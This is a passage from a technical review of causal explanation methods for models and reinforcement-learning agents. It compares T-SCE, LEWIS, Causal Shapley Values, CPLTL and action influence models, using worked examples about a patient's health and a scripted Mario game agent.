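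**Masking** removes an intermediate node and connects its neighbours directly. The new link's coefficient is the product of the coefficients along the path it replaces. For example, if we mask last year's mobility, the mobility of two years ago becomes a direct reason for today's, with a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The program then applies the explanation rules to the new link. The paper also suggests masking age, since it isn't useful to explain that Hans is old because he was old last year.

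They intend masking for linear graphs. If that means simple chains, multiplying the links is enough, but the product alone can mislead when several routes connect two variables. Suppose we mask nutrition in the explanation of Hans's health. The route from age through nutrition becomes a link of 0.2 × 0.24 = +0.048, but age already has a direct link to health of −0.08, and the sketch doesn't include a step for combining the two. The correct value is their sum, −0.032, which preserves "because of his high age". A program that replaced the old link with the new one would produce "although he is old".

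The third operation, **Leave-N-Out**, smooths over short interruptions in noisy data, where a long run of identical reasons may break for a single year and then resume. It gives the odd year the same sequence number as its neighbours, so that one sentence covers the whole period. It can also overwrite that year's rule results to match. Smoothing is reasonable for a reader who wants only the broad trend, but the sentence may then be false for the odd year. If Hans's health was above average that year, a smoothed explanation would still give low health as the reason for his low mobility.

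### Direct and total effects

The generated sentences give Hans's high age as a reason for his poor health. In the static equations, though, age also improves nutrition, and this benefit outweighs the direct harm of age to health. Each extra year raises health by 0.1 overall, so someone 10 years older than average should score a point above average on health. The noise moves the starting value by only about half a point (if the 3% is a standard deviation), so an old, well-nourished patient in poor health, such as Hans, is unusual in these data. Most patients with poor health are young and eat badly. For them, T-SCE would generate the explanation that their health is poor because of their bad nutrition, although they are young.

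The two signs belong to different quantities. The direct effect of age on health is the change in health when age changes and every variable in between stays fixed. The total effect is the change in health when those variables respond to age as well. For linear models, *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) expresses the direct effect as the partial derivative, which is the coefficient on the arrow, and the total effect as the total derivative. T-SCE attaches "because" and "although" to single arrows, so these words describe direct effects.

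Over time there is a further complication. The previous year's values have a weight of 0.6, so nutrition takes years to respond fully to a change in age, while the direct harm begins at once. Suppose that we could make a patient one year older, keep him a year older than he would have been, and otherwise leave the equations to run. In the mth year, counting the year of the change as the first, his health would differ by

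0.1 − 0.6ᵐ × (0.1 + 0.12m)

| Year | Total effect on health |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.032 |
| 2 | −0.022 |
| 3 | +0.001 |
| 5 | +0.046 |
| 10 | +0.092 |
| Long run | +0.1 |

The extra year of age lowers his health for two years, makes almost no difference in the third and raises it from then on. The direct coefficient stays at −0.08 throughout. The answer to "Does age make him less healthy?" therefore depends on the time span, which T-SCE's questions cannot include.

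The total effect over any span is the sum of the effects along its paths. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows that, in models that run over time, the total effect splits into the effect along any chosen set of paths and the effect along all the others. In the first year, the direct path contributes −0.08 and the path through nutrition contributes +0.048.

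Whether to report the direct or the total effect depends on the question. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also protects against thrombosis indirectly, by preventing pregnancies, which raise the risk of it. Researchers studying the pill's biology want the direct effect, because the total effect depends on how likely the women studied are to become pregnant. Courts hearing discrimination cases also ask about direct effects. They want to know whether an employer would have acted differently if the applicant's race or sex had been different and everything else the same. But the total effect is needed to measure how much good a drug does a population, because it includes the effects of any aspirin that patients take for the drug's side effects.

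T-SCE is better than SCE here. Its explanation includes a sentence that gives Hans's high age as one reason for his good nutrition, so a careful reader can find the beneficial route. However, she cannot tell which route is stronger because the sentences contain no numbers.

### Comparison with LEWIS and Causal Shapley Values

Rödling and colleagues compared T-SCE with two methods that return numbers. They call the comparison "very asymmetric" because they knew of no other method that gives structural causal explanations over time, and these two have different purposes and assumptions. The other two methods explain the output of a predictive model, so the researchers turned the patient data into a classification problem. They coded every variable as above or below average, included last year's values as extra inputs, and trained models to predict whether a patient's mobility was above or below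 average. They examined 100 random patients whose predicted mobility was below average.

The first method is LEWIS, which takes its name from the philosopher David Lewis. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, built it to explain decisions such as the rejection of a loan. Its sufficiency score is the probability that a negative decision would have been positive had one attribute been different:

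SUF = Pr(positive decision if X were x | X = x′, the decision was negative, other attributes k)

Maeve, a rejected applicant, has a sufficiency score of 28% for loan purpose, which means she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the loan for furniture. For approved applicants, LEWIS uses a necessity score, the probability that a worse value of an attribute would have led to rejection. Irrfan's necessity score for credit history is 53%, so he would have had a 53% chance of rejection with a worse history. Exact scores require the causal graph and the assumption that raising an attribute never turns an approval into a rejection. Without that assumption, the data determine only upper and lower bounds.

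LEWIS also counts indirect influence. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices by customers' distance from competitors' stores. The algorithm never used income, but poorer customers lived further from those stores, so income influenced the prices. A LEWIS score combines direct and indirect influence without separating them, which makes it closer to a total effect.

For the patients, Rödling and colleagues computed sufficiency scores from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They ran the calculation in reverse, from the category a patient was not in to the one he was in. For several patients, every variable scored around zero. Where the scores did differ, last year's mobility varied the most. The researchers object that the method doesn't separate direct from indirect causes, that it gives different variables for different patients, and that anyone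 who doesn't already know whether a category helps or harms can find out only by trial and error.

The zeros may be informative, though. A score near zero means that switching one variable hardly ever changes the predicted category, as we would expect if the other inputs are enough to determine it. T-SCE would still give such a patient two reasons for his low mobility, without indicating that neither is decisive alone. It also gives every patient the same variables, because it takes them from a graph that is the same for everybody, and this is not obviously an advantage.

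Causal Shapley Values are closer to what T-SCE computes. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. As with the counterfactual Shapley values described earlier, the method adds inputs one at a time and averages over orders. Here the value of a set S of inputs is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

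This is the model's average prediction when an intervention sets the inputs in S to the patient's values and the other inputs change in response. Each input's share therefore includes its indirect effects, and Heskes and colleagues show how to split the share into a direct and an indirect part. The symmetric version averages over all orders of the inputs, while the asymmetric version uses only those in which causes come before their effects, which gives causes further back a larger share.

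The static equations for health show how much the choice matters. For a patient who is 20 years older than average and whose nutrition is 2 points above average, they give a health of −0.2 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = −2.8 points relative to the average.

| Method | Share of age | Share of nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions, whose signs T-SCE uses | −4 | +1.2 |
| Symmetric Causal Shapley Values | −1 | −1.8 |
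| Asymmetric Causal Shapley Values | +2 | −4.8 |

Each row adds up to −2.8. The first row gives the familiar explanation that his health is bad because he is old, although he eats well. The last row gives the reverse explanation, that his health is bad because of his nutrition, although he is old. This also makes sense, because people 20 years older than average usually score 10 points above average on nutrition in this model. He scores only 2 points above, so he eats badly for his age. The first row compares him with the average patient, while the last compares his diet with that of people his age.

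Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicted bicycle rentals in Washington. On a day in October and another in December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Shapley values that capture only direct effects attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and symmetric causal values put weight on both. They suggest that asymmetric values may be preferable when causes follow a clear order in time. But asymmetric values can change a lot if someone adds an arrow of zero strength to the causal graph. For example, if two interchangeable inputs are each responsible for ¼ of a prediction, such an arrow changes their shares to 0 and ½.

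Hans's data have a clear order in time, but Rödling and colleagues used the symmetric version because the asymmetric one tends to favour the earliest cause, last year's age. They trained a model on about 500,000 samples. Last year's mobility had a large influence, which is consistent with T-SCE's "mostly". They found last year's health more important than this year's, although only this year's health has a direct arrow to this year's mobility. They think this year's health lost importance because it is involved in so many indirect effects. Their set-up may also have contributed, since they treated all four of last year's variables equally, without the known arrow from last year's health to last year's mobility.

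They add that finding out whether a variable helps or harms requires a comparison with patients of above-average mobility. But a Shapley value already has a sign. If a patient's low health has a negative value, it lowered his predicted mobility, and "because" is the right word. It would be easy to turn the values into T-SCE-style clauses, but unlike T-SCE's own clauses, these would describe total effects.

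The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, and nobody read the three kinds of output to see which helped. The researchers generated the data, so they knew how much each cause truly contributed to each patient's mobility and could have scored each method against those values. T-SCE would have had an unfair advantage in such a test because it received the true graph and its signs as input.

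## How are an agent's actions and their feedback explained?

Hans's tree contains no decisions, since equations determine his nutrition, health and mobility. For an agent, the full-time graph unrolls the feedback loop between state and action into a chain, and a program can follow reasons back along it as it does for Hans.

Two kinds of arrow alternate along this chain. A policy arrow runs from the state to the action and represents what the agent responds to. An environment arrow runs from the action, or from the earlier state, to the next state and represents what the world does in return. Mario's run at the Goomba has these reasons:

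1. He runs at the enemy because the power-up is gone and the enemy is still there (policy).
2. The power-up is gone because he ran into it a frame earlier (environment).
3. He ran into it because he had been heading for it (environment).
4. He had been heading for it because both it and the enemy were on the board (policy).
5. They were on the board because the game put them there at the start, which the model does not explain.

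Rewriting Mario's program changes only the policy arrows, while new game rules change only the environment arrows, so anyone who wants to change his behaviour needs to know which kind an arrow is. T-SCE does not distinguish between them, so the reader has to work out whether a reason concerns Mario's policy or the game's rules.

### Earlier causes and later effects

A retrospective explanation follows the arrows backwards to earlier or simultaneous causes. Rödling and colleagues generate an anticipative explanation by running the same tree recursion forwards, from an action to its expected effects.

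Anticipative sentences are worded differently. The words "because" and "although" depend on the actual values of the cause and the effect, and the effect has no value yet while the game is running. An anticipative sentence therefore uses only the sign of the coefficient, as in "targeting the enemy has a positive effect on colliding with the enemy". In a complete recording, the missing values can be read from later frames, and the paper allows for fuller explanations in that case.

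Rödling and colleagues find it intuitive that explaining behaviour involves consequences as well as causes. But an expected effect is a purpose only if the agent acted because of it. An agent with a fixed routine does not act for that reason, so an anticipative explanation of its behaviour is only a forecast. Given a correct graph, the forecast would be the same if the agent had chosen the same action at random.

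### The game and its scripted player

A player in CoinRunner starts with 20 points and loses one per second until he reaches the goal. A gold coin is worth five points, and hitting the enemy with the power-up is worth nine. The game places the objects at random.

The researchers wrote several scripted players, including a "Coincollector", an "Optimal" player and the "Killer", which always makes Mario get the power-up, kill the enemy and then go to the goal. Killing the enemy gains points overall only if the detour takes less than nine seconds, but the Killer's script does not depend on distance. Someone who thought the Killer was trying to score points would wrongly expect it to skip an enemy that was too far away.

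They recorded 500 rollouts of a Killer agent that very occasionally departs from its usual behaviour. An interaction takes several frames. Mario targets an object, then collides with it, and the object is gone in the next frame.

They identify the target using cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two directions, which allows only one target at a time. "Targeting" therefore presumably means moving towards something. If so, Mario might appear to target an enemy that only happened to be in front of the power-up.

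### Three contexts

The Killer's behaviour depends on what is left on the board, so Rödling and colleagues define three contexts based on which objects are in the current frame, and learn a graph for each. In the table, P means "the power-up exists", E means "the enemy exists" and T means "Mario targets the enemy", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Context | P | E | Mario's target | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
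| Power-up and enemy exist | 1 | 1 | power-up | 0 |
| Only the enemy exists | 0 | 1 | enemy | 1 |
| Neither exists | 0 | 0 | goal | 0 |

Separate graphs make sense when an arrow changes its sign, but for the Killer's choice of target they turn out to be unnecessary. In all three rows,

T = E − P

This formula could fail only if there were a power-up without an enemy, and none of the contexts has that combination. A single linear graph could therefore represent this part of the script exactly, with a coefficient of +1 from the enemy's existence and −1 from the power-up's. The explanation would be that Mario targets the enemy because it exists and because the power-up does not, and someone who had read the script would give the same answer.

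### Learning the graphs

Rödling and colleagues learned the graphs from the recordings using three methods. The first was lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The second combined vector autoregression (VAR) with a Granger test and kept only statistically significant arrows. VAR uses linear equations to predict every variable from the previous values of all of them, and a Granger test checks whether one variable's past improves the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past provides. The third was VARLiNGAM, which extends VAR by using the shape of the noise to find the direction of arrows within a single time step.

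They applied each method to each rollout and averaged the resulting graphs.

Because arrows could run only from one frame to the next, the learners had no direct way to represent the Killer's response to what is on the board now. They had to express the script through the previous frame. An object exists now if it existed one frame ago and Mario was not colliding with it then. With C for a collision with the enemy and D for a collision with the power-up, the script becomes

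Tₜ = Eₜ₋₁ − Cₜ₋₁ − Pₜ₋₁ + Dₜ₋₁

(This assumes that Mario still counts as targeting the enemy in the frame where they collide.) A correct learned graph would have these four arrows into T but none from Tₜ₋₁, because the script never checks what Mario was targeting before.

### Rules for yes-or-no variables

For Hans, a why-question compares a value with the population average. For Mario, it only makes a statement about a variable, and it is valid if the variable is yes-or-no and the statement is true. The researchers dropped the averages partly because random placement makes the rollouts differ in length. Read strictly, the definition also rules out questions about what Mario did not do, such as why he ignored the coin.

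The event being explained must have happened, so its value is always 1. The choice of word then depends on the sign of the coefficient and the value of the cause.

| Coefficient | Cause | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | because it happened |
| + | 0 | although it did not happen |
| − | 1 | although it happened |
| − | 0 | because it did not happen |

(The printed definition covers only "because". The published sentences also contain "although", evidently for cases that fail the test.)

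One of the published reasons for targeting the enemy is "because the player did not collide with the enemy". The coefficient from collision to targeting is negative, since a collision removes the enemy and Mario then turns to something else. There was no collision in the previous frame, so the cause is 0, and Mario is now targeting the enemy, so the effect is 1. A negative coefficient and a cause of 0 correspond to the last row of the table. The clause reads oddly but is correct, because a collision would have left Mario with no enemy to target.

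These rules produce the same wording as the test against the average, because 0 is always below the average of a yes-or-no variable that takes both values, and 1 is always above it. Like that test, they ignore how far a value is from the average. Any event with a negative coefficient is given as a reason whenever it doesn't happen, even if it almost never happens. For example, one published explanation of why Mario ran into the goal includes the reason that the game had not ended.

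The rules work better for Luigi, a second player with the same script, who runs at the Goomba by mistake. The coefficient for having the power-up is positive, but Luigi does not have it, so the explanation is that he targets the enemy "even though the player had not collected the powerup". Mario's explanation gives his power-up as a reason for the same action, so the conjunction shows which player acted out of character.

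It doesn't show why Luigi did so. The main reason given in the published sentence is that he was already targeting the enemy. If the power-up was still on the board, E − P was 0, and nothing in the script explains his run. The cause would then be the player's deliberate unreliability, which is part of the unmodelled influence that T-SCE never reports.

### Why did Mario target the Goomba?

We can check the learned reasons against the script because the researchers wrote it. Mario targets the enemy during actions 23 to 28 of one recording, and each reason below refers to the previous frame.

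| Reason | In the script? | Lasso | VARLiNGAM | Granger and VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was already targeting the enemy | no | mostly because | because | mostly because |
| He did not collide with the enemy | yes | because | because | because |
| The enemy existed | yes | not given | because | not given |
| The power-up did not exist | yes | because | not given | because |
| He had collected the power-up | yes, in effect | because | not given | because |

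None of the three graphs shows the whole rule. Lasso and the Granger method both detect the power-up but include it twice, because in any game that starts with a power-up, its being absent is equivalent to its having been collected. The VARLiNGAM graph omits the power-up, so a reader would expect Mario to attack any enemy in sight, even when the power-up is still on the board and an attack would end the game.

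Rödling and colleagues limited the number of reasons per explanation, which may account for some omissions. The longest published lists have four reasons, so the limit may have excluded the enemy's existence as a fifth reason for Lasso and the Granger method. But VARLiNGAM gives only three reasons, so the limit probably does not explain why it omits the power-up.

The anticipative explanations are less accurate. They list the effects of targeting the enemy on the next frame.

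| Stated effect on | Lasso | VARLiNGAM | Granger and VAR | What the game's rules imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding with the enemy | + | + | not given | a real effect |
| Targeting the enemy | + | + | + | Mario continues because the situation does |
| The enemy's existence | + | + | + | no effect; the enemy was there first |
| Collecting the power-up | not given | + | not given | no effect; Mario already has it |
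| The score | − | − | − | it falls by a point a second anyway |
| Killing the enemy | − | not given | − | the wrong sign |
| Targeting the goal | − | − | − | only one target at a time |
| Targeting the gold coin | not given | not given | − | only one target at a time |

The negative effect on killing the enemy is the most misleading entry, since Mario kills the enemy by running at it. The enemy is alive while he approaches it and usually still alive one frame later, so the data show a correlation between approaching the enemy and the enemy being alive. The negative effect on the score is misleading for a similar reason, because the nine points come only after a collision, at least two frames after Mario targets the enemy, while the anticipative explanations cover only the next frame.

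Following the arrows one step further would help. In the Lasso graph, targeting the enemy has a coefficient of 0.056 on colliding with it in the next frame, and colliding has a coefficient of 4.338 on the score in the frame after that, which multiply to +0.24 points. T-SCE's recursion could trace this path, but the published explanations stop before reaching it.

### Small coefficients

In all three graphs, the main reason Mario jumped on the Goomba is that he was targeting it, with coefficients of 0.056 for Lasso, 0.059 for VARLiNGAM and 0.04 for the Granger method. The coefficients from targeting the goal to running into it are 0.044, 0.055 and 0.023, in the same order.

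These coefficients are small mainly because an approach takes many frames. With yes-or-no variables, the coefficient is roughly how much targeting an enemy raises the probability of a collision in the next frame. If a player targets an enemy for 20 frames and hits it at the end, only one of those frames is followed by a collision, which gives a coefficient of 0.05. Targeting can therefore be necessary for a collision and still have a small coefficient. None of the published reasons includes the distance to the enemy, which determines when the collision happens.

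The estimated effects of a collision can also be compared with the game's rules. Hitting the enemy with the power-up adds nine points, kills the enemy and removes it from the board, so the coefficients should be 9, 1 and −1. Lasso gives 4.338, 0.483 and −0.479, and the Granger method gives 4.458, 0.486 and −0.486. All six are about half of the correct value. This could happen if about half of the rollouts contributed no effect to the average, or if collisions lasted two frames. T-SCE uses the signs of the coefficients, which are all correct.

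VARLiNGAM gives a similar value for the score (4.331) but does not list the enemy's death or disappearance. It lists positive effects on the power-up's existence (0.23) and on targeting it (0.15), as if hitting the enemy brought the power-up back. This may be because the bonus, the death and the disappearance all register in the same frame. VARLiNGAM normally links such changes with arrows within the frame, but the researchers excluded those arrows.

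The answers about the goal contain further errors. VARLiNGAM's explanation is that Mario ran into the goal although he had already collected the power-up, but the script sends him to the goal only after he has collected it. The Granger method gives the existence of the gold coin as a reason, but the Killer ignores coins.

### How much the experiment supports

Many of the reasons only repeat the action. "Mario targets the enemy mostly because he was targeting it" does not explain why he started, and asking about each earlier frame gives the same answer back to the start of the run. Filtering out variables that explain themselves, as Rödling and colleagues suggest, would help here because the Lasso explanation would then contain only facts on which the script depends. It would not help with the jump, where the only reason from Lasso and the Granger method is that Mario was targeting the enemy.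 The published explanations also don't go back to when he fetched the power-up. To do so, the tree would have to cross into another context, which the definition permits.

The graphs may not be causal. Rödling and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "want to assume" the graphs are causal "for the moment". All three methods look for variables that help predict later ones, and in these recordings the best predictor of Mario's next action is his current one. The assumption is easy to test with a scripted player in a simulated game. The researchers could have removed the power-up or changed Mario's target mid-run and restarted the game from that point, as methods that simulate other actions do.

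Howard and Kunze, who work on robots and self-driving cars, recommend building such graphs and their equations from what engineers already know about motion, control and planning, rather than learning them. They argue this because equations for high-level behaviour are much harder to find than arrows, and because recordings of agents are sometimes unsuitable for discovery methods. For the Killer, this would mean copying the policy from the script. It would not work for agents whose policy is a large neural network, which are the agents people most need explained.

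In every frame of the second context, the power-up is missing and the enemy is present. A variable that never changes cannot help predict anything, so a regression on those frames alone could not show that Mario attacks because the power-up is gone. Yet Lasso and the Granger method both identify this cause, probably because Rödling and colleagues added "margin frames", presumably from just outside the context, and a little noise. If so, the most important reason in the explanation depends on a few frames at the context's edges. Rödling and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

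They also knew the script when they defined the contexts, so their choice of contexts already contained much of what the graphs were supposed to reveal. With an unfamiliar agent, someone would first have to find out which conditions change its behaviour. T-SCE stores the context with every node of the tree, so a sentence could begin "When the power-up is gone and the enemy is still there", although the published sentences don't begin this way.

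Finally, the paper reports no accuracy score or user study for the game. The researchers promise "more accurate and informative explanations" in the introduction, but they use the game only as a demonstration and move the learned graphs to an appendix as inessential to it. They could have run the comparison with the script above on every frame of all 500 rollouts without collecting new data. The later user study by Zečević and colleagues concerns everyday subjects, and the video game again only provides examples.

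### Keeping the cycle

In *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025) handle feedback without unrolling. They keep one node per variable and allow the causal graph to contain cycles. Cycles are a problem in a static model because all the equations must hold at once. If A copies B and B copies A, both can be 0 or both can be 1, and the equations don't determine which.

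They solve this by letting every equation take one time step. Each variable's new value depends only on the values one step earlier, so a starting state and a series of outside influences determine a single history, which they call a computation. In the example of A and B, if both start at 0, they stay at 0.

A simplified Mario, who reaches any target in one step, needs three equations:

Target ← power-up if P = 1; enemy if P = 0 and E = 1; otherwise goal

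P ← 0 if Target = power-up; otherwise P

E ← 0 if Target = enemy; otherwise E

The target depends on the power-up and the power-up depends on the target, which is the feedback loop. Starting with both objects on the board and no target, the equations give this history:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | none | power-up | power-up | enemy | enemy | goal |

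Mario keeps heading for each object for one step after it has gone, because his response also takes a step.

Gladyshev and colleagues then define a logic, CPLTL, for statements about such histories. It combines interventions with linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "next", "until", "previously" and "since". Interventions carry a date, so P(0) ← 0 removes the power-up at step 0. With ○ for "at the next step", the statement

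[P(0) ← 0] ○(Target = enemy)

is true at step 0. Without a power-up, Mario would have gone for the enemy at step 1 instead of step 3.

The same technique can test the reasons the learned graphs produced. Mario targets the enemy at step 4. At step 3, he was already targeting it, the enemy existed, and the power-up did not. We can change each of these facts and see what happens at step 4.

| Change at step 3 | Target at step 4 |
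|---|---|
| None | enemy |
| Mario targets the goal | enemy |
| The power-up exists | power-up |
| The enemy does not exist | goal |

Lasso and the Granger method marked his earlier target with "mostly" as a reason for his next one. That reason fails the test because changing the earlier target makes no difference to what he targets next. The two conditions in the script pass the test.

The exact time steps matter a great deal in such statements and are easy to get wrong. In an example from the paper, a medicine cures a patient only if she takes it on two consecutive days. She takes it at steps 2, 4 and 5 and recovers at step 6. An extra dose at step 1 would have brought her recovery forward to step 3, because she also takes a dose at step 2. The first version of the paper instead states that an extra dose at step 0 would have done this, but by the paper's own equations that dose would have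 had no effect, because she takes nothing at step 1.

Gladyshev and colleagues prove that a program can check any CPLTL statement in time polynomial in the size of the model, provided that the outside influences eventually repeat. They measure this size by counting each equation as a complete table of inputs and outputs, and every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the length of these tables. The method is therefore efficient over long histories, but not necessarily with many variables.

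CPLTL also requires much more knowledge than T-SCE, because someone must supply the complete equations, including the policy. It does not yet handle probabilities. Nor does it choose which causes to mention or put them into words, so a person or another program has to propose each statement for it to check. Every direct effect takes exactly one step, although Gladyshev and colleagues show in an extended version that models with longer delays are equivalent to one-step models.

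Howard and Kunze combine features of both approaches. Their graph has a fixed size and includes nodes that fetch a variable's value from the previous time step. It looks cyclic, but each trip around the loop moves one step back in time, so the calculation matches the one on an unrolled graph without storing a copy for every time step. Another kind of node switches between two inputs at a chosen time, so an engineer can use the recorded history up to that time and a counterfactual one from then on. Ordinary unrolling usually needs a separate copy of the graph for each history.

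## How do counterfactual methods explain sequences of decisions?

Some methods compute what would have happened if something had been different, and build an explanation by comparing that with what did happen. These methods differ mainly in what they change, which may be the agent's action, the state it acts in, the rewards it plans for, or the behaviour of other agents. By contrast, T-SCE does not compute alternatives, and CPLTL computes them only for changes that somebody proposes.

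### Tracing an action to its rewards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early example, the action influence model, for agents that learn a policy by trial and error. The model is an SCM with an action attached to each arrow, so a variable can have several equations, one for each action that influences it.

The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and train soldiers to destroy an opponent. The agent has four actions and nine state variables. If it builds a supply depot, the new number of depots depends on its number of workers. If it trains a marine, its new number of units depends on its numbers of depots and barracks. If it attacks, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed depend on how many units it has. These two destruction counts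 have no arrows leading out of them, which makes them reward variables in the model.

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows forward from the depots to the agent's units, and then to the destroyed units and buildings. It keeps only the beginning and end of a long chain, so the reader learns the action's immediate effect and its goal. This anticipative explanation extends to the rewards, whereas the published T-SCE explanations of CoinRunner extend only one frame ahead.

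To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the actual situation with a simulated one in which the alternative action would have been the better choice. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. In the simulated situation, the agent has three depots instead of one, and everything else is the same. The resulting explanation is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, which helps it reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

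This sentence doesn't say that with three depots the agent would have been expected to build barracks, which is the most useful result of the comparison. The printed definition also doesn't explain where the three comes from, because it simulates the variables that building barracks leads to, and the number of depots isn't one of them.

A person has to draw the causal graph. A regression then learns its equations while the agent trains, and each step of the game updates only the equations for the action the agent took. None of these equations represents the agent's policy, so the program predicts the next action by calculating how far each equation's prediction is from the variable's current value and picking the action with the largest difference. With linear equations, these predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot,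 whose continuous actions the model cannot handle well.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing and asked "why" and "why not" questions about them. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

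| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| The action is likely to increase a relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Action influence model, detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Action influence model, simpler graph | 10.90 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both baselines, but the detailed ones did not. Participants rated the simpler causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations, but not significantly easier to understand. Compared with no explanation, the simpler causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. None of the four measures of trust changed significantly, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

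The study shows that the explanations helped people predict the agent, which satisfaction ratings can't show, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that action influence models represent the environment rather than the policy. The models therefore explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

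### Naming a later action

The follow-up first studied how people explain an agent in their own words. Thirty participants watched the StarCraft II agent and wrote 240 explanations. Many referred to something the agent would do later, such as needing barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water lets ice form, and the ice causes an accident.

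A distal explanation adds the later action to the sentence. It combines three components:

1. A decision tree learns to imitate the agent's policy from recordings. It has no more leaves than the agent has actions, so that the reasons stay short.
2. The action influence graph removes any condition in the tree that is not causally relevant to the action, and supplies the goal.
3. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences, predicts the later action that the current one makes possible.

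For "why not" questions, the program looks for a small change that would lead to a different branch of the tree. For example, suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the tree's branch for that action requires more than two barracks. The program lowers the number to 1.99, which changes the tree's prediction to "build barracks", and the explanation can then contrast three barracks with two. This identifies a condition for the other action in the tree, but the agent itself may not use that condition.

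The main full-sentence example explains why an agent trains a marine instead of building barracks. The explanation is that the agent has fewer units than the optimal number of 18, so training a marine is more desirable because it enables an attack toward the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The 18 is again unexplained. In the accompanying calculation, the agent has 10 units and the counterfactual number is 5.

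The decision tree predicted the agent's actions better than the action influence model in all six test environments. Its accuracy was 97.4% in StarCraft II and 68.0% for the walking robot. For the robot, the tree predicts the wrong action about once in every three decisions, and its explanation then describes a choice the agent did not make. Even when the prediction is correct, the tree may have used different conditions from the agent's policy to reach the same action.

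Madumal and colleagues then ran a study in which 90 people each saw all three types of explanation, in different scenarios. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Scenario | No explanation | Action influence | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an opponent | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

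The paper gives two different figures for action influence explanations in the first scenario. Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than action influence explanations only in the third. Ratings of explanation quality followed the same pattern, with distal explanations clearly ahead on all four measures only in the third scenario.

Madumal and colleagues leave the reason for this to future research. One possibility is that participants in the shared task had to choose their own next action, and the explanation included something the agent was preparing to do. Someone who knows what a partner will soon need can work out how to help without understanding much about the partner's policy.

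### Learning the graph from experience

Both methods need a hand-made graph, which becomes impractical in larger environments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from recordings of the agent. A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current state and action.

Their graph has two layers. The current state and action variables are in the first, and the next state and any other outcomes are in the second. Arrows run only from the first layer to the second, much as they run only between frames in the CoinRunner experiment. To decide whether to draw an arrow from an input uᵢ to an output vⱼ, the program tests whether uᵢ still helps to predict vⱼ once all the other inputs are known:

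uᵢ is a parent of vⱼ if and only if uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given u₋ᵢ

where u₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except uᵢ. This gives a single graph for all actions. Neural networks then learn the equations and assign a weight to each parent, and this weight depends on the action. If the weight is below a threshold for a certain action, the program leaves the arrow out when it explains that action. The result is an action influence model that nobody had to draw.

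To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps with the agent's policy, or uses the recorded steps if it has them. It copies the graph for each step and highlights every path that leads from the action to a reward. It can do the same for an action the agent did not take.

One example is a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The state consists of six numbers: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. When asked why the agent builds a supply depot, the program finds a chain with two branches. The agent needs a depot before it can build barracks, which produce marines, and the number of depots limits how many marines it can have.

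The learned graph has no arrow from workers to money, although in the game more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues say this is because the agent built too few workers during training for the effect to show up in the data. The graph is wrong about the game, but it may still explain the agent correctly, because in this task the agent learned its policy with the help of the same model. An agent whose model contained no benefit from workers would have had little reason to build them. This is the main argument for using one model both to train an agent and to explain it. It does not apply to their moon-landing example, where they fitted the model after training.

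Yu and colleagues checked the method's accuracy in an artificial environment with known causes and deliberately misleading correlations. The method classified 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the weights without first searching for a graph. In the marine task, using the weights alone produced false explanations, such as that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

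These figures concern the model of the world. The policy selects the later actions in the simulation, but the chain doesn't explain why. Like an action influence model, the chain shows what an action leads to, and the reader has to assume that the agent acted to bring about those effects.

### Explaining the calculation behind a policy

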